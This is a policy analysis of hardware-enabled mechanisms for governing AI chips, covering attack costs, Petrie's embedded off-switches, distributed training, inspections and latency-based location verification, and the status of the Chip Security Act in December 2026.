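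*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions, found limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice, citing the CNAS and RAND reports. An enclosure around an AI chip has to let out heat and let through very fast connections to other chips, which complicates its design.

Lennart Heim, a prominent researcher on governing AI through control of computing power, has urged people to temper their enthusiasm for HEMs. Ansari reports that Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield have also warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and entrench imbalances of power. This objection would apply even if nobody could break the controls.

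Andreas Schumacher makes a different kind of criticism in *Trusted Chips*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. He argues that politicians use the word "trusted" for several unrelated aims, including cybersecurity, reliable supply, trade protection and export control. Most of these concern what comes into a country, but export control concerns what leaves it, and an adversary may still be able to obtain a chip that is safe for its owner to use. He also notes that microcontrollers, microprocessors and permanent memory chips make up only about 20 to 30 percent of the semiconductor market, and that much of the rest, such as sensors, is too simple to run security functions. This is a strong objection to a general requirement for trusted chips, but a very weak one to a requirement limited to data-center accelerators.

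The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) said in March 2026 that it opposed smuggling but could not support "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms. It warned that complex and unproven security features could damage global trust in American chips and hurt exports. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill covers only data-center GPUs, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

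In a similar complaint, trade associations wanted proof that location checks work at global scale before Congress required them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called this a Catch-22, since nobody can prove a mechanism at global scale without deploying it, and said that prototypes already run on H100s. NVIDIA's decision in November 2026 to require its monitoring service for some foreign cloud companies has since weakened the claim that location checks are untested. The decision provides little evidence about mechanisms that would restrict a chip, because the service only reports.

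Both sides also cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in back door for the government, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, presents it as a warning about government requirements for chips and notes that only one commercial phone ever used it. The December paper from CNAS agrees that the Clipper chip was a bad design and offers Apple's Secure Enclave as a better one. But Apple's customers chose to buy a device that protects their own data, whereas a foreign buyer of a governed AI chip would be accepting one that protects someone else's policy. That puts the governed chip closer to the Clipper chip's position in the market.

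### The same differences, read both ways

Each feature that separates AI accelerators from consumer devices can support either side.

| Difference | Read as a help | Read as a hindrance |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer units, each worth more | Makers can register every chip and afford better protection | Attackers can justify spending more on each chip |
| Custody in data centers | Inspectors know where to look | Owners control the building and can work undisturbed |
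| Need for thousands of chips | Opening them one by one takes too long | One shared software flaw could unlock them all |
| State attackers | A state bound by an agreement has to hide its attacks | States have laboratories, spies and possible access to factories |
| No hobbyists | Nobody publishes free tools | Nobody publishes early warnings |
| Vendor software | The vendor can refuse updates and support to violators | A large owner can keep old versions or write its own |
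| Renewal of licenses | Owners must install fixes to keep their chips running | The keys that sign licenses become a target |
| Need for mutual trust | Rivals can check each other's promises | Buyers suspect a back door and look for other suppliers |

In some rows both readings are correct. Without hobbyists, free tools will be rarer but secret breaks will last longer, so the net effect depends on the attacker. A smuggler with no engineers would need the free tools, but a government laboratory would not. The effect of scale depends on the type of attack, since needing thousands of chips is a serious obstacle to someone who must open each one but almost none to someone with a class break. For vendor software and renewal, the effect depends on how long an owner can manage without the manufacturer.

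### Four possible goals

Even complete agreement about the chips would not settle the dispute, because the two sides often have different goals. A government might want a HEM to prevent all misuse, make it expensive, delay it or make it detectable, and the same mechanism can achieve one of these goals but fail at another.

Suppose a government owns 100,000 governed AI chips and its laboratory finds a way to unlock them that takes one technician one day per chip. It assigns 50 technicians, who work every day of the year. The figures are invented, but they show how the goals come apart:

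- **Prevention** fails on the first day, when the first chip runs without its lock.
- **Cost** is not much of an obstacle. If each technician costs $1,000 a day, unlocking a chip adds $1,000 to its price, which is small for a data-center accelerator.
- **Delay** is considerable. The technicians unlock 5,000 chips in 100 days but need almost five and a half years for the whole fleet, by which time many of the chips will be obsolete.
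- **Detection** depends on things outside the chip. The opened packages are easy to recognize, but only if an inspector sees them.

With a class break, the same government could unlock the fleet in days, and there might be no opened packages to find.

Rohlf judges HEMs mostly by the first goal. When he asks for a nearly perfect implementation, he has in mind an export control that must keep computing power from a determined state for years. Ansari applies the second goal to companies and nonstate groups and the fourth to states. CNAS's later paper aims at detection and deterrence when it discusses smuggling, but its proposed cap on the size of chip clusters is meant to ensure that exported chips cannot train the most advanced systems. This is prevention, which requires a much stronger lock than detection or deterrence. Both sides give the least attention to delay, although the DRM record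 offers the most relevant measurements for that goal.

In his CSIS paper, Schumacher suggests that 80 percent compliance might be enough for a trade measure and that an export control agency might accept 95 percent, while critical defense systems could need more. If a country receives 100,000 chips, 95 percent compliance still leaves 5,000 outside the rules, which would be far too few to match the largest training clusters but could be plenty for a smaller dangerous project.

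Detection also helps only if officials act on it. By the time a location check reveals that a chip has reached a prohibited country, the new owner has it and may keep using it. But officials can learn from the check which reseller to investigate and which company to stop supplying. Detection is therefore more useful against buyers who want more chips next year than against one who already has enough.

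The choice of goal matters most when a government decides whether the lock should supplement an existing export policy or replace part of it. CNAS proposes a firmware license as an extra precaution on chips that the United States already planned to export, so if somebody broke it, the government would be roughly where it is now. But CNAS also suggests that better security features could justify relaxing the rules for lower-risk customers in China, and Petrie expects licensing to open sales that export restrictions would otherwise prohibit. If somebody broke the lock on those chips, a rival would have computing power that it would never have received without the lock. Supporters can reasonably accept an imperfect mechanism as an extra precaution, but when it replaces export restrictions, Rohlf's demanding standard is much closer to the right one.

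## Running thousands of unlocked chips at full performance

Unlocking a single game console is enough to play pirated games on it, but a single unlocked AI chip is of little use to a company that trains the most advanced models, because training such a model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. An attacker who has to open those chips one by one must repeat the work thousands of times, and may end up with chips too slow or unreliable for a large training run. How much this helps the defender depends on the kind of attack and on whether the attacker's project needs thousands of closely connected chips.

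### What it costs to unlock a fleet

A simple model adds up three expenses:

total cost = cost of finding the attack + (number of chips × cost per chip) + value of chips destroyed

Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, or $300 million in total, and spends $20 million finding a way to unlock them. All the figures in this example are assumptions, but the chip price is realistic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses $25,000 for an H100 and $28,000 for NVIDIA's related GH200.

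If the $20 million of research produces a class break, applying it might cost $50 a chip, which brings the total to $20.5 million, about 7% of what the chips cost. If it produces a per-chip attack, each chip might require $20,000 of skilled work and equipment time, and 30% of the chips might be ruined. The owner would then spend $200 million on the work and lose $90 million worth of chips. With the research, the total is $310 million, more than the whole fleet was worth, and only 7,000 chips would still work.

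The second result depends heavily on the assumed difficulty. If practice cut the work to $1,000 a chip and the losses to 5%, the same per-chip attack would cost $45 million, or 15% of the fleet's price.

Keeping the original assumptions and changing only the size of the fleet gives these totals, with each shown as a share of the chips' price:

| Chips | Price of the chips | Class break | Per-chip attack |
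|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | $24 million | $20 million (84%) | $43 million (180%) |
| 10,000 | $300 million | $20.5 million (7%) | $310 million (103%) |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | $25 million (0.8%) | $2.9 billion (97%) |

Relative to its price, a large fleet is therefore no harder to unlock than a small one. With a class break, which is what Rohlf fears, it is much easier, because the same research unlocks more chips.

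The price of the chips is also only a rough guide to what an attacker would pay. An attacker who can buy another company's chips has no reason to spend more than it would cost to get the same performance from them. By Rahman's figures, 26 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at $26,000 each, can do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 16 H100s, so matching one H100 takes about $43,000 worth of Huawei chips. In the 10,000-chip example, each working chip costs about $32,000 after a class break and $74,000 after a per-chip attack, including the purchase price. A buyer who could get enough Huawei chips would prefer them to the per-chip attack but not to the class break. If Huawei chips were scarce, the buyer might pay the $74,000.

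### Petrie's embedded off-switches

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, from September 2025, is a detailed attempt to make every chip expensive to attack. His earlier firmware license might give an attacker a single point to defeat. The newer design puts thousands of small "security blocks" in each accelerator, and each block controls some circuit that the chip needs for normal work. A block operates as follows:

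1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the circuit it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner would probably pass the nonce on to whoever authorizes the chip's use, such as a national regulator.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce. The owner can't reuse an old license or one meant for another block.
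4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation takes one unit off the allowance. When none is left, the block stops its circuit until another license arrives.

Petrie chose to make the chips depend on fresh licenses because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location, possibly a shielded room with no internet connection. His main version of the block also stores no secret, so an attacker who read everything in it would find only a public key, which can't create licenses.

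Petrie's smallest example of a controlled circuit is a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of the data's address. He would put the lock's transistors right next to the switch's, so that anyone trying to cut out the lock would risk breaking the switch. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

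Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so he can tolerate an attacker who unlocks a few. The main attacker he considers is a secret project outside government with about $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise. This is a demanding test, because that budget allows $100,000 for each of 10,000 chips. Under the assumptions of the earlier per-chip example, an attacker who wanted 10,000 working chips would have to buy about 14,300 and spend roughly $734 million on chips, research and unlocking. Servers and networking would add to this, but the total might still fit the budget. Making an attack cost more than the chips is therefore not enough to stop the attacker Petrie has in mind.

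Petrie argues that the design reverses the defender's usual disadvantage. An attacker normally needs only one success, but here defeating one block leaves thousands of others working. Disturbing the power supply, as Gaasedelen did to the Xbox One, is unreliable even against a single target. The blocks could also make their checks at random times, so that one disturbance would not catch them all at the right moment.

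Physically altering the blocks, as a state laboratory might do with an ion beam, is less likely to succeed the more blocks a chip has. Suppose an attacker must alter all N blocks on a chip, each alteration succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the chip. The chip then survives with probability p^N. If p is 0.999, the chance of survival is 37% with 1,000 blocks and about 0.005% with 10,000. At 10,000 blocks, the attacker would ruin about 22,000 chips for each one they unlocked. To have an even chance of unlocking such a chip, they would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 14,400 alterations.

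This calculation assumes that the alterations succeed or fail independently. Failures would probably cluster on some chips, since a badly aligned tool might ruin many blocks on the same chip. If so, more chips would survive than the formula predicts.

The assumption that one failure ruins the chip matters even more. With 10,000 blocks and p at 0.999, an attacker would damage about ten controlled circuits on a typical chip. If a chip could still do useful work with 20 of them broken, about 99.8% of chips would remain usable. The design's strength therefore depends on every controlled circuit being essential.

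Petrie writes in his introduction that an attacker has to defeat "every single" block, but the design he describes requires defeating only a majority. If half the blocks were enough, the chance of survival would rise to 61% with 1,000 blocks and 0.7% with 10,000. Using 10,000 blocks would therefore still create a serious obstacle, while 1,000 would mostly be a nuisance. An attacker might also write software that uses only parts of the chip that no block controls. To prevent this, Petrie proposes checking that every path for data or computation in the finished layout passes through several blocks.

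### One flaw in every block

Because the thousands of blocks are identical, they also share any design mistake. Petrie gives the example of a timing error that lets an attacker change the usage allowance without a license. If software could trigger such an error, it could do so in every block on every chip, with no risk of damage. The p^N calculation would no longer apply, and the cost of the attack would fall back toward $20.5 million. A stolen key for signing licenses would also work on every chip.

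Petrie proposes keeping the blocks simple enough for engineers to check mathematically and mixing several independently designed types on each chip. One of his alternative designs uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and the nonce determines which 50 of them each license reveals. A hundred licenses, which Petrie considers enough for about five years, would reveal at most half of the bits. An attacker who had recorded all hundred licenses would still need about 34 million guesses to forge another, which would take about a year if the block accepted one guess a second.

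Mixing designs makes a class break more expensive, but only in proportion to the number of designs. If a chip had five types of block and each took $20 million to defeat, the research would cost $100 million. That is $10,000 a chip for a fleet of 10,000 and $1,000 a chip for a fleet of 100,000. If defeating a majority of the blocks were enough and the types were equally common, the attacker would need to defeat only three of the five types.

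Ansari doubts that a secure block would fit within 40,000 transistors. Smart cards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to detect power disturbances and to keep their power use from revealing secrets, and Ansari thinks Petrie's budget leaves little room for it. Petrie's main design stores no secrets, so the concern about revealing them is weak there, but it applies to his alternatives that do store them. All of his designs need to detect power disturbances. However, the H100 has room for larger blocks, since 10,000 blocks of 200,000 transistors each would use only 2.5% of its transistors.

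Ansari also observes that blocks spread across a chip have no common enclosure to protect them. A single security processor inside an enclosure is easier to protect physically, but an attacker then has only one target to defeat.

### Slow and unreliable chips

Even after unlocking enough chips, an attacker has to make them work together. Usually, all the chips training a large model complete a step, exchange their results and then start the next step together. A slow chip delays the others, and a failed one can stop the whole run.

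Failures are common even among chips that nobody has tampered with. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training a model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate, a fleet of 10,000 chips would have a failure about every five hours. If unlocking made the chips ten times as likely to fail, there would be a failure about every half hour.

A partial unlock would also be a problem for synchronized training, because a few chips at 70% of full speed would slow down all the others. Cryptocurrency miners could make good use of partly unlocked graphics cards because each card mined by itself.

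These problems help the defender only if the attack damages or slows the chips. A software exploit, like the one that removed NVIDIA's mining limiter, leaves the hardware as it was. An attacker who opened the chips physically could test them afterward and throw out the bad ones. In the cost model, chips that are too unreliable to use count as destroyed.

### Training with less communication

New training methods reduce the need for identical, reliable chips with fast connections. The best known, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), divides the chips into groups and gives each group its own copy of the model. Each group trains on its own share of the data for many steps before exchanging anything with the others. The groups then combine their changes to the model and continue training from the combined version.

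*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods often reduce the exchanges between copies by a factor of up to 500. The early versions still required every group to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that removed this requirement. A central program combines updates from whichever groups are ready, and a group that has failed catches up when it returns.

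In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without failed chips. Training in eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time and produced models that were about as good. This method also worked on a mixture of two types of Google chip that ran at different speeds. Unlocked chips that fail often or run slowly would benefit in the same way. However, the failures were simulated, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is small for a leading model.

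Other developers have used low-communication methods over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by volunteers, most of whom contributed a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The participants compressed their updates to less than 1/146 of the original size. On standard tests the model came close to Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run, in which 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days.

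Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest of these projects had used about a thousandth of the computation of the biggest conventional training runs. It also found that splitting the work among eight groups instead of one is like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation to train an equally good model. Epoch AI considers even larger internet runs technically feasible, but doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips to match the leading developers this decade. A company or government that already holds thousands of chips would not need to gather them from volunteers.

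Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modeled a well-funded developer trying to evade a rule requiring registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer spreads its chips over small sites with connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than those in a data center, and trains for up to two years. Rahman set a target of 10^25 arithmetic operations, above which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers. Reaching it would take 544 chips across 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing the work in one place.

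The penalty grows with the size of the project. For 10^26 operations, Rahman's developer would need 4,706 sites with about 75,000 chips in total, costing $3.8 billion. The sites would be too small to hold a model that could make good use of that much training, so the result would be no better than an efficient conventional run with about a fifth of the computation. These estimates extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman acknowledges that they are very uncertain at the upper end.

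Low-communication training is a serious problem for HEMs that limit the size of a cluster. Ansari describes a proposal to restrict each chip to less than one gigabyte per second when communicating outside its approved group. That is 80 times the capacity Rahman assumes for an entire site. Fixed groups of chips, which Rahman lists as a way to block low-communication training, would block it only if the limit were far lower. In Rahman's model, cutting each site's connection to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10^25-operation run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. A chip with a limit that strict might be hard to use for legitimate work.

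An operating license holds up much better, because spreading the work over many sites is inefficient and an attacker would have to unlock more chips. If low-communication training tripled the fleet in the earlier example, the cost of the per-chip attack would rise from $310 million to $890 million, but the cost with a class break would rise only from $20.5 million to $21.5 million.

### Projects that need fewer chips

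Much AI work does not require thousands of chips to act as one machine. Inference, or running a finished model, needs only enough connected chips to hold one copy of the model. An owner with 10,000 chips can run many copies side by side, and a failed chip interrupts only the copy it was running.

Developers also use inference to train models to reason. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model. In a run called INTELLECT-2, the startup Prime Intellect collected these attempts from more than 800 machines over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the machines producing the attempts used four times as much computing power as the ones updating the model. An attacker could therefore do most of the computation for this kind of training on scattered chips of uneven quality.

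Fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, takes even less computation. Ansari cites an estimate that it typically requires less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. If the original training occupied 10,000 chips for three months, an attacker could fine-tune the model on 100 chips within three months. Ansari also cites research showing that some models far below the usual regulatory thresholds can pose significant safety risks, and that lowering the thresholds to cover them would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work. A lock designed to stop the use of 10,000 chips offers little protection against these smaller projects unless it also makes a small number of chips hard to unlock.

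Even training a large model from scratch can take fewer than a thousand chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an openly documented run to train a model on 18 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The run uses 11 NVIDIA systems with 72 GPUs each, or 792 in all, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). It was planned to take about three months and 2.7×10^24 operations. That is about 4% of Rahman's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, but close to the total for DeepSeek-V3, a prominent Chinese model.

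A fleet of that size corresponds to the 800-chip row in the table, where finding the attack accounts for nearly all the cost of a class break and almost half the cost of a per-chip attack. A developer who got a working method from someone else would avoid that expense and could unlock 800 chips for about $40,000 with a class break. A per-chip attack would still cost $23 million, nearly as much as the chips themselves.

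## Data centers, inspections and owners who attack their own chips

Opening thousands of chips by hand takes months and a place to work undisturbed. Supporters of HEMs point out that AI chips, unlike consoles in people's living rooms, are kept in data centers with guards, cameras and access logs. This security helps only if the guards work for someone who wants the chips' restrictions to stay in place.

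### Two kinds of custody

A cloud company that intends to obey the rules protects its chips from outsiders by keeping its servers behind locked doors and recording who enters. A thief or a bribed employee would have to get past those precautions to work on even one chip. Game consoles have never had such protection. It costs the government almost nothing, because the company would guard such expensive equipment anyway.

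An exported chip may instead belong to the party the controls are meant to restrain. In that case, the data center's locks and guards keep inspectors out. The owner controls the chip's power, its network connection and the server it plugs into, and can practice attacks on spare chips even if that ruins a few. Console hackers also had physical access to their machines, but few had a large supply of identical ones.

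Many owners fall somewhere in between. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. The executive complained about new layers of compliance but said the company would adopt NVIDIA's monitoring software if that helped its customers get approved for chips. A business like this has little reason to attack its own hardware while it hopes to buy more.

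Chips can also move from one kind of custody to the other. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that the routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on October 1, 2026. According to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) in *5G CATS*, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about their buyers. They note that investigators have had to reconstruct such cases from shipping and payment records months or years afterward.

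A trusted data center operator can still have untrusted customers. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in other countries' data centers, and inspections and location checks would not detect this because the chips are where they should be and nobody has tampered with them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, issued rules on remote access to address this. Martin reports that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

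### How many chips there are

Supporters also say, correctly, that AI chips are easier to track because there are fewer of them than consumer devices, but the gap has narrowed. In October 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He expected Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, to reach 20 million through 2026, compared with 4 million for the earlier Hopper generation. He counted two GPUs in each Blackwell package, so the 20 million come to about 10 million packages.

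Sony had sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles by then, and phone makers sell more than a billion smartphones a year. PlayStation 5s outnumber NVIDIA's recent data-center chips by about six to one, and smartphones outnumber the chips by far more.

The number of owners is a better argument against the comparison with consumer DRM. A console maker deals with tens of millions of households, while one data center may hold tens of thousands of accelerators. If 10 million chips sat in groups of 10,000, an inspectorate would have 1,000 sites to cover. Smuggled chips are the exception, because nobody knows how many buildings they are in.

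### What a random sample can find

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a share *p* of the chips is missing or altered, and an inspector picks *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1% of the chips missing or altered and a sample of 300, this comes to 95%. The result depends strongly on the share:

| Share missing or altered | Chance that a sample of 300 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
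|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

A sample of 300 chips works about as well for a fleet of 10 million as for one of 10,000, so the rapid growth in the number of accelerators does little to weaken this method.

Random sampling is less useful when a small absolute number of chips is dangerous. Suppose somebody diverts 800 chips, enough for a training run like Open Athena's. If they came from a single fleet of 100,000, inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 91% chance of finding at least one missing. If they came from all over a country with a million chips, the chance would be only 21%, and inspectors would need to check about 3,700 chips to raise it to 95%.

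The formula also holds only if inspectors recognize every bad chip they check. A missing chip is fairly easy to notice, but an altered one may look normal from the outside and carry the right serial number. If 1% of the chips were altered and inspectors recognized only half of the altered chips they checked, they would find at least one in a sample of 300 78% of the time. If they recognized a tenth, the figure would be 26%. Tamper evidence is valuable mainly because it helps inspectors recognize more of the altered chips.

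### Dummy servers and other ways to fool an inspector

Sampling works if the inspector has a complete list of the chips, chooses from it freely, and sees the real hardware. Owners can try to undermine each of these conditions.

The best-documented case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the company, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Epoch AI puts the value of the diverted chips at $2.5 billion. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the conspirators put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers and set them out for inspectors in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the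 inspection.

An inspector who only read stickers would have been fooled however large the sample. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of the people who meet the inspectors, testing whether the equipment runs, and looking for signs that somebody has moved a label. A stronger check is to power on a chip and request attestation, because a dummy has no device key and cannot produce the signature.

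Advance notice also weakens an inspection. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day, or keep them in place until the inspectors leave, as the Malaysian shell company in CNAS's example did with its 2,400 chips. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or at short notice.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest having owners send chips to the inspectors instead. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time. Inspectors could also check for tampering much more thoroughly than in a crowded server hall.

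They argue that removing chips for inspection would be a small burden because data centers replace failed chips all the time. In one study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs, the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the owner of 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year, so a yearly sample of 300 from that fleet would add nearly seven times as many removals. The burden looks light only if BIS spreads the sample over many owners, and it would then learn less about each one.

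Live video is even cheaper, but an owner could substitute synthetic footage. To make this harder, the auditor can direct the camera unpredictably or ask staff to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as moderately effective, and on-site visits and return requests as highly effective.

All of these methods check declared chips. The two authors recall that the IAEA's early inspections focused on declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Comparing records can reveal a gap that a visit to one site would miss. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported from NVIDIA.

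### Measuring distance by the speed of light

Location verification can run every day without a visit. The most developed version sends a chip a ping, a short message that demands an immediate reply:

1. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

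Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by fiber. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and every router adds some delay. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fiber, so an owner with a radio link along the whole route could keep the chip up to 1,500 km away.

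This is precise enough for some borders. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan or mainland China. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so the same test there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds.

An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply therefore doesn't show where the chip is, and the owner has to produce a fast one to pass. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, set out the method for AI chips and argued that it would be harder to fake than GPS. The method is much less precise than GPS, but the paper judged it precise enough for export controls.

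The weak point is the extra time the verifier has to allow for honest delays. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond lets an owner keep the chip about 100 km of fiber farther away. If a chip at the approved site would normally answer in 3 milliseconds and the landmark accepts anything under 10, the owner could keep the chip about 700 km away and relay its replies through the approved site.

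One proposal would reduce the slack by building a 5G radio into the same package as the GPU, so that replies no longer pass through the owner's server and the public internet. Each data center would have a private 5G cell run by a licensed carrier. In simulations, the system caught every attempt to relay replies from 300 km away, while ordinary 5G service needed a distance of 2,000 km to catch them all. The simulations covered only one device in an otherwise idle cell. The design also needs new chip packages and assumes that the owner cannot tamper with them.

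Honest chips can also trigger false alarms. Rajaraman and colleagues set their threshold so that one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. A regulator checking 100,000 chips a day would therefore get about 100 late replies from chips that had never moved. To avoid false alarms, they propose flagging a chip only if it replies late in nine or more of 1,000 checks. If late replies are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged.

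Timing checks would have made the Super Micro scheme more difficult. The dummies could not have signed anything, and a real chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would have needed at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore by fiber. Chips that never answered would have given investigators a reason to visit. But the method works only after somebody installs a chip and connects it to a network, so it would not catch a diversion from a warehouse before the first check was due.

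### How good the available checks are

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most skeptical of the favorable assessments. CSET compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and preferred a central ping system with physical inspections to follow up its leads. It expects such a system to help enforcement and raise smugglers' costs, but it also found "significant shortcomings" that it thinks policymakers have largely overlooked.

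One limit of location verification is its precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to only a third of a millisecond of uncertainty in the signal's round-trip time. Even at that accuracy, the check could not tell an approved data center from a warehouse across town.

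CSET agrees with Avellar and Grunewald on combining pings with visits, but it considers pings more robust than having owners mail in chips, while Avellar and Grunewald give both methods their highest rating. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks, and call these costs low compared with chipmakers' profits. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial."

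CSET would let companies try different methods before BIS mandated any. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and have a certified third party run the landmarks. Whoever controls a landmark can falsify its measurements, and a chipmaker that earns money from sales to a region has a conflict of interest if it also operates the servers that check for smuggling there.

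Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA runs, is the closest thing to a deployed system. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA has not announced when its requirement for foreign cloud companies will begin. Rajaraman and colleagues note that customers can disable or remove the software. If the software stops reporting, NVIDIA could treat that as a warning and send someone to the site, and it says it will continue to check customers' sites in person. The service covers about 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers reportedly took to China in two years.

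The H100 prototypes suggest that a chip can report its location, as does Representative Foster's account of NVIDIA's private view, which Newsroom America relayed. It is harder to engineer a chip that reports its location accurately when its owner is determined to falsify the report.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

In July 2026 the Senate was preparing to include the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). By early December only Tim Scott's approval was missing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave it on December 3, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to add this bill and two others. Congress expected to release the combined text within days. The act was not yet law on December 4, but it will probably pass, because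 Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The act is meant to find diverted chips, and it may not allow the government to disable them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes an earlier text of the bill, which said it could not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." If that clause survives, the law will produce reports about chips that can still run anywhere, and an owner who ignores the consequences could keep using them without breaking any protection on them.

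### When the device key leaves the chip

Every ping relies on the device key. If an owner extracted the key from a chip in another country, a cheap computer at the approved site could answer with that key, and no improvement in timing would expose it.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, May 2026) responds to this threat by proposing a test that doesn't need the key. The test relies on tiny manufacturing differences that make supposedly identical GPUs behave slightly differently. It makes the many processors on a GPU race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. The order differs from chip to chip. It also changes with a number that the verifier supplies, so the owner cannot simply replay an old answer.

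In a test on 24 NVIDIA H200s, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised that to 100%. A test this small is weak evidence of accuracy across fleets of thousands, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, is moved or heats up.

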